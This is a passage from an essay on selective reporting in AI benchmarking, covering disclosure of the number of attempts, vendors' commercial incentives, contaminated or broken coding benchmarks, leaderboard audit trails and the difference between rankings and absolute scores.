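In this situation, reporting the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them is usually enough. One sentence, such as "We examined 300 directions and describe the two with the largest effects", helps readers judge how sceptical to be. The measured effects of all 300 can go in a data file. Leutenegger listed 24 failed predictions in a paper he wrote alone, so some of this is feasible without a large team. Researchers can keep stricter rules, such as registered reports, for the later study that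 tests whether the two directions are real.

Reuel and colleagues made a similar compromise. Their framework accepts partly completed records as useful and leaves early decisions and pilot runs to preregistration systems. They display what is missing and let readers judge, rather than assigning grades. This avoids punishing small teams for incomplete forms, but it also gives large companies little reason to complete them.

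### Commercial incentives

A company that sells access to a model puts itself at a disadvantage by headlining its failures, especially if its competitors don't. Ganhotra describes how coding scores from launch announcements come to be used in sales presentations and purchasing decisions. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for the previous model, but it gave no results for competitors and didn't describe the benchmark's contents. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this was the only internal benchmark or the most flattering of several.

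Unfavourable benchmark results can also damage a whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a United States defence agency's 1987 speech benchmark showed that the leading AI methods couldn't beat simpler statistical ones, which contributed to a long decline in funding. Researchers who hide failures may therefore be protecting their field as well as their own careers, though in this case the benchmark correctly identified the better methods.

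Companies publish some unfavourable information, but not always with the same prominence or detail as favourable results. Anthropic and OpenAI have both noted signs that models had memorised problems from popular coding benchmarks. These warnings appeared in a footnote and beside an asterisk, while the scores they qualify were headline figures. In July 2026 OpenAI found that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. But it didn't publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't recalculate older scores without the broken ones.

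A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of being the first to disclose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a leaderboard operator could accept a settings file with each score and show beside the score which fields the developer had completed. Ganhotra goes further and proposes that there be no leaderboard unless an audit trail accompanies the scores. The trail would cover what reviewers removed from the benchmark, any hidden requirements in its tests, precautions against leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. An operator could also report how many private variants each developer tested. These measures would reduce selective reporting within a leaderboard more than selection between leaderboards, because developers could still choose which ones to enter.

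### When rankings hold but scores do not

Some researchers think critics of benchmarks worry too much about exact scores, because a benchmark can rank models correctly even when every score is wrong. Image recognition provides good evidence for this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, the field's best-known benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

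Equal weight matters even to readers who care only about rankings. If every developer inflates its score by 3 points, the scores are wrong but the order is still right. The order holds only if everyone inflates by a similar amount, however, and a developer that tests many private variants can overtake a better model whose developer tested only one. The ImageNet models had all faced the same new test under the same conditions, and selective reporting prevents that kind of comparison.

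A buyer also can't tell from a ranking whether the better model is worth a higher price, nor can an interpretability researcher tell whether any of the ranked sparse autoencoders has found the features of interest. Absolute scores matter most when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, a developer that restricts any model that succeeds in more than half of the trials on a hazard test needs an accurate success rate, which a ranking doesn't provide.
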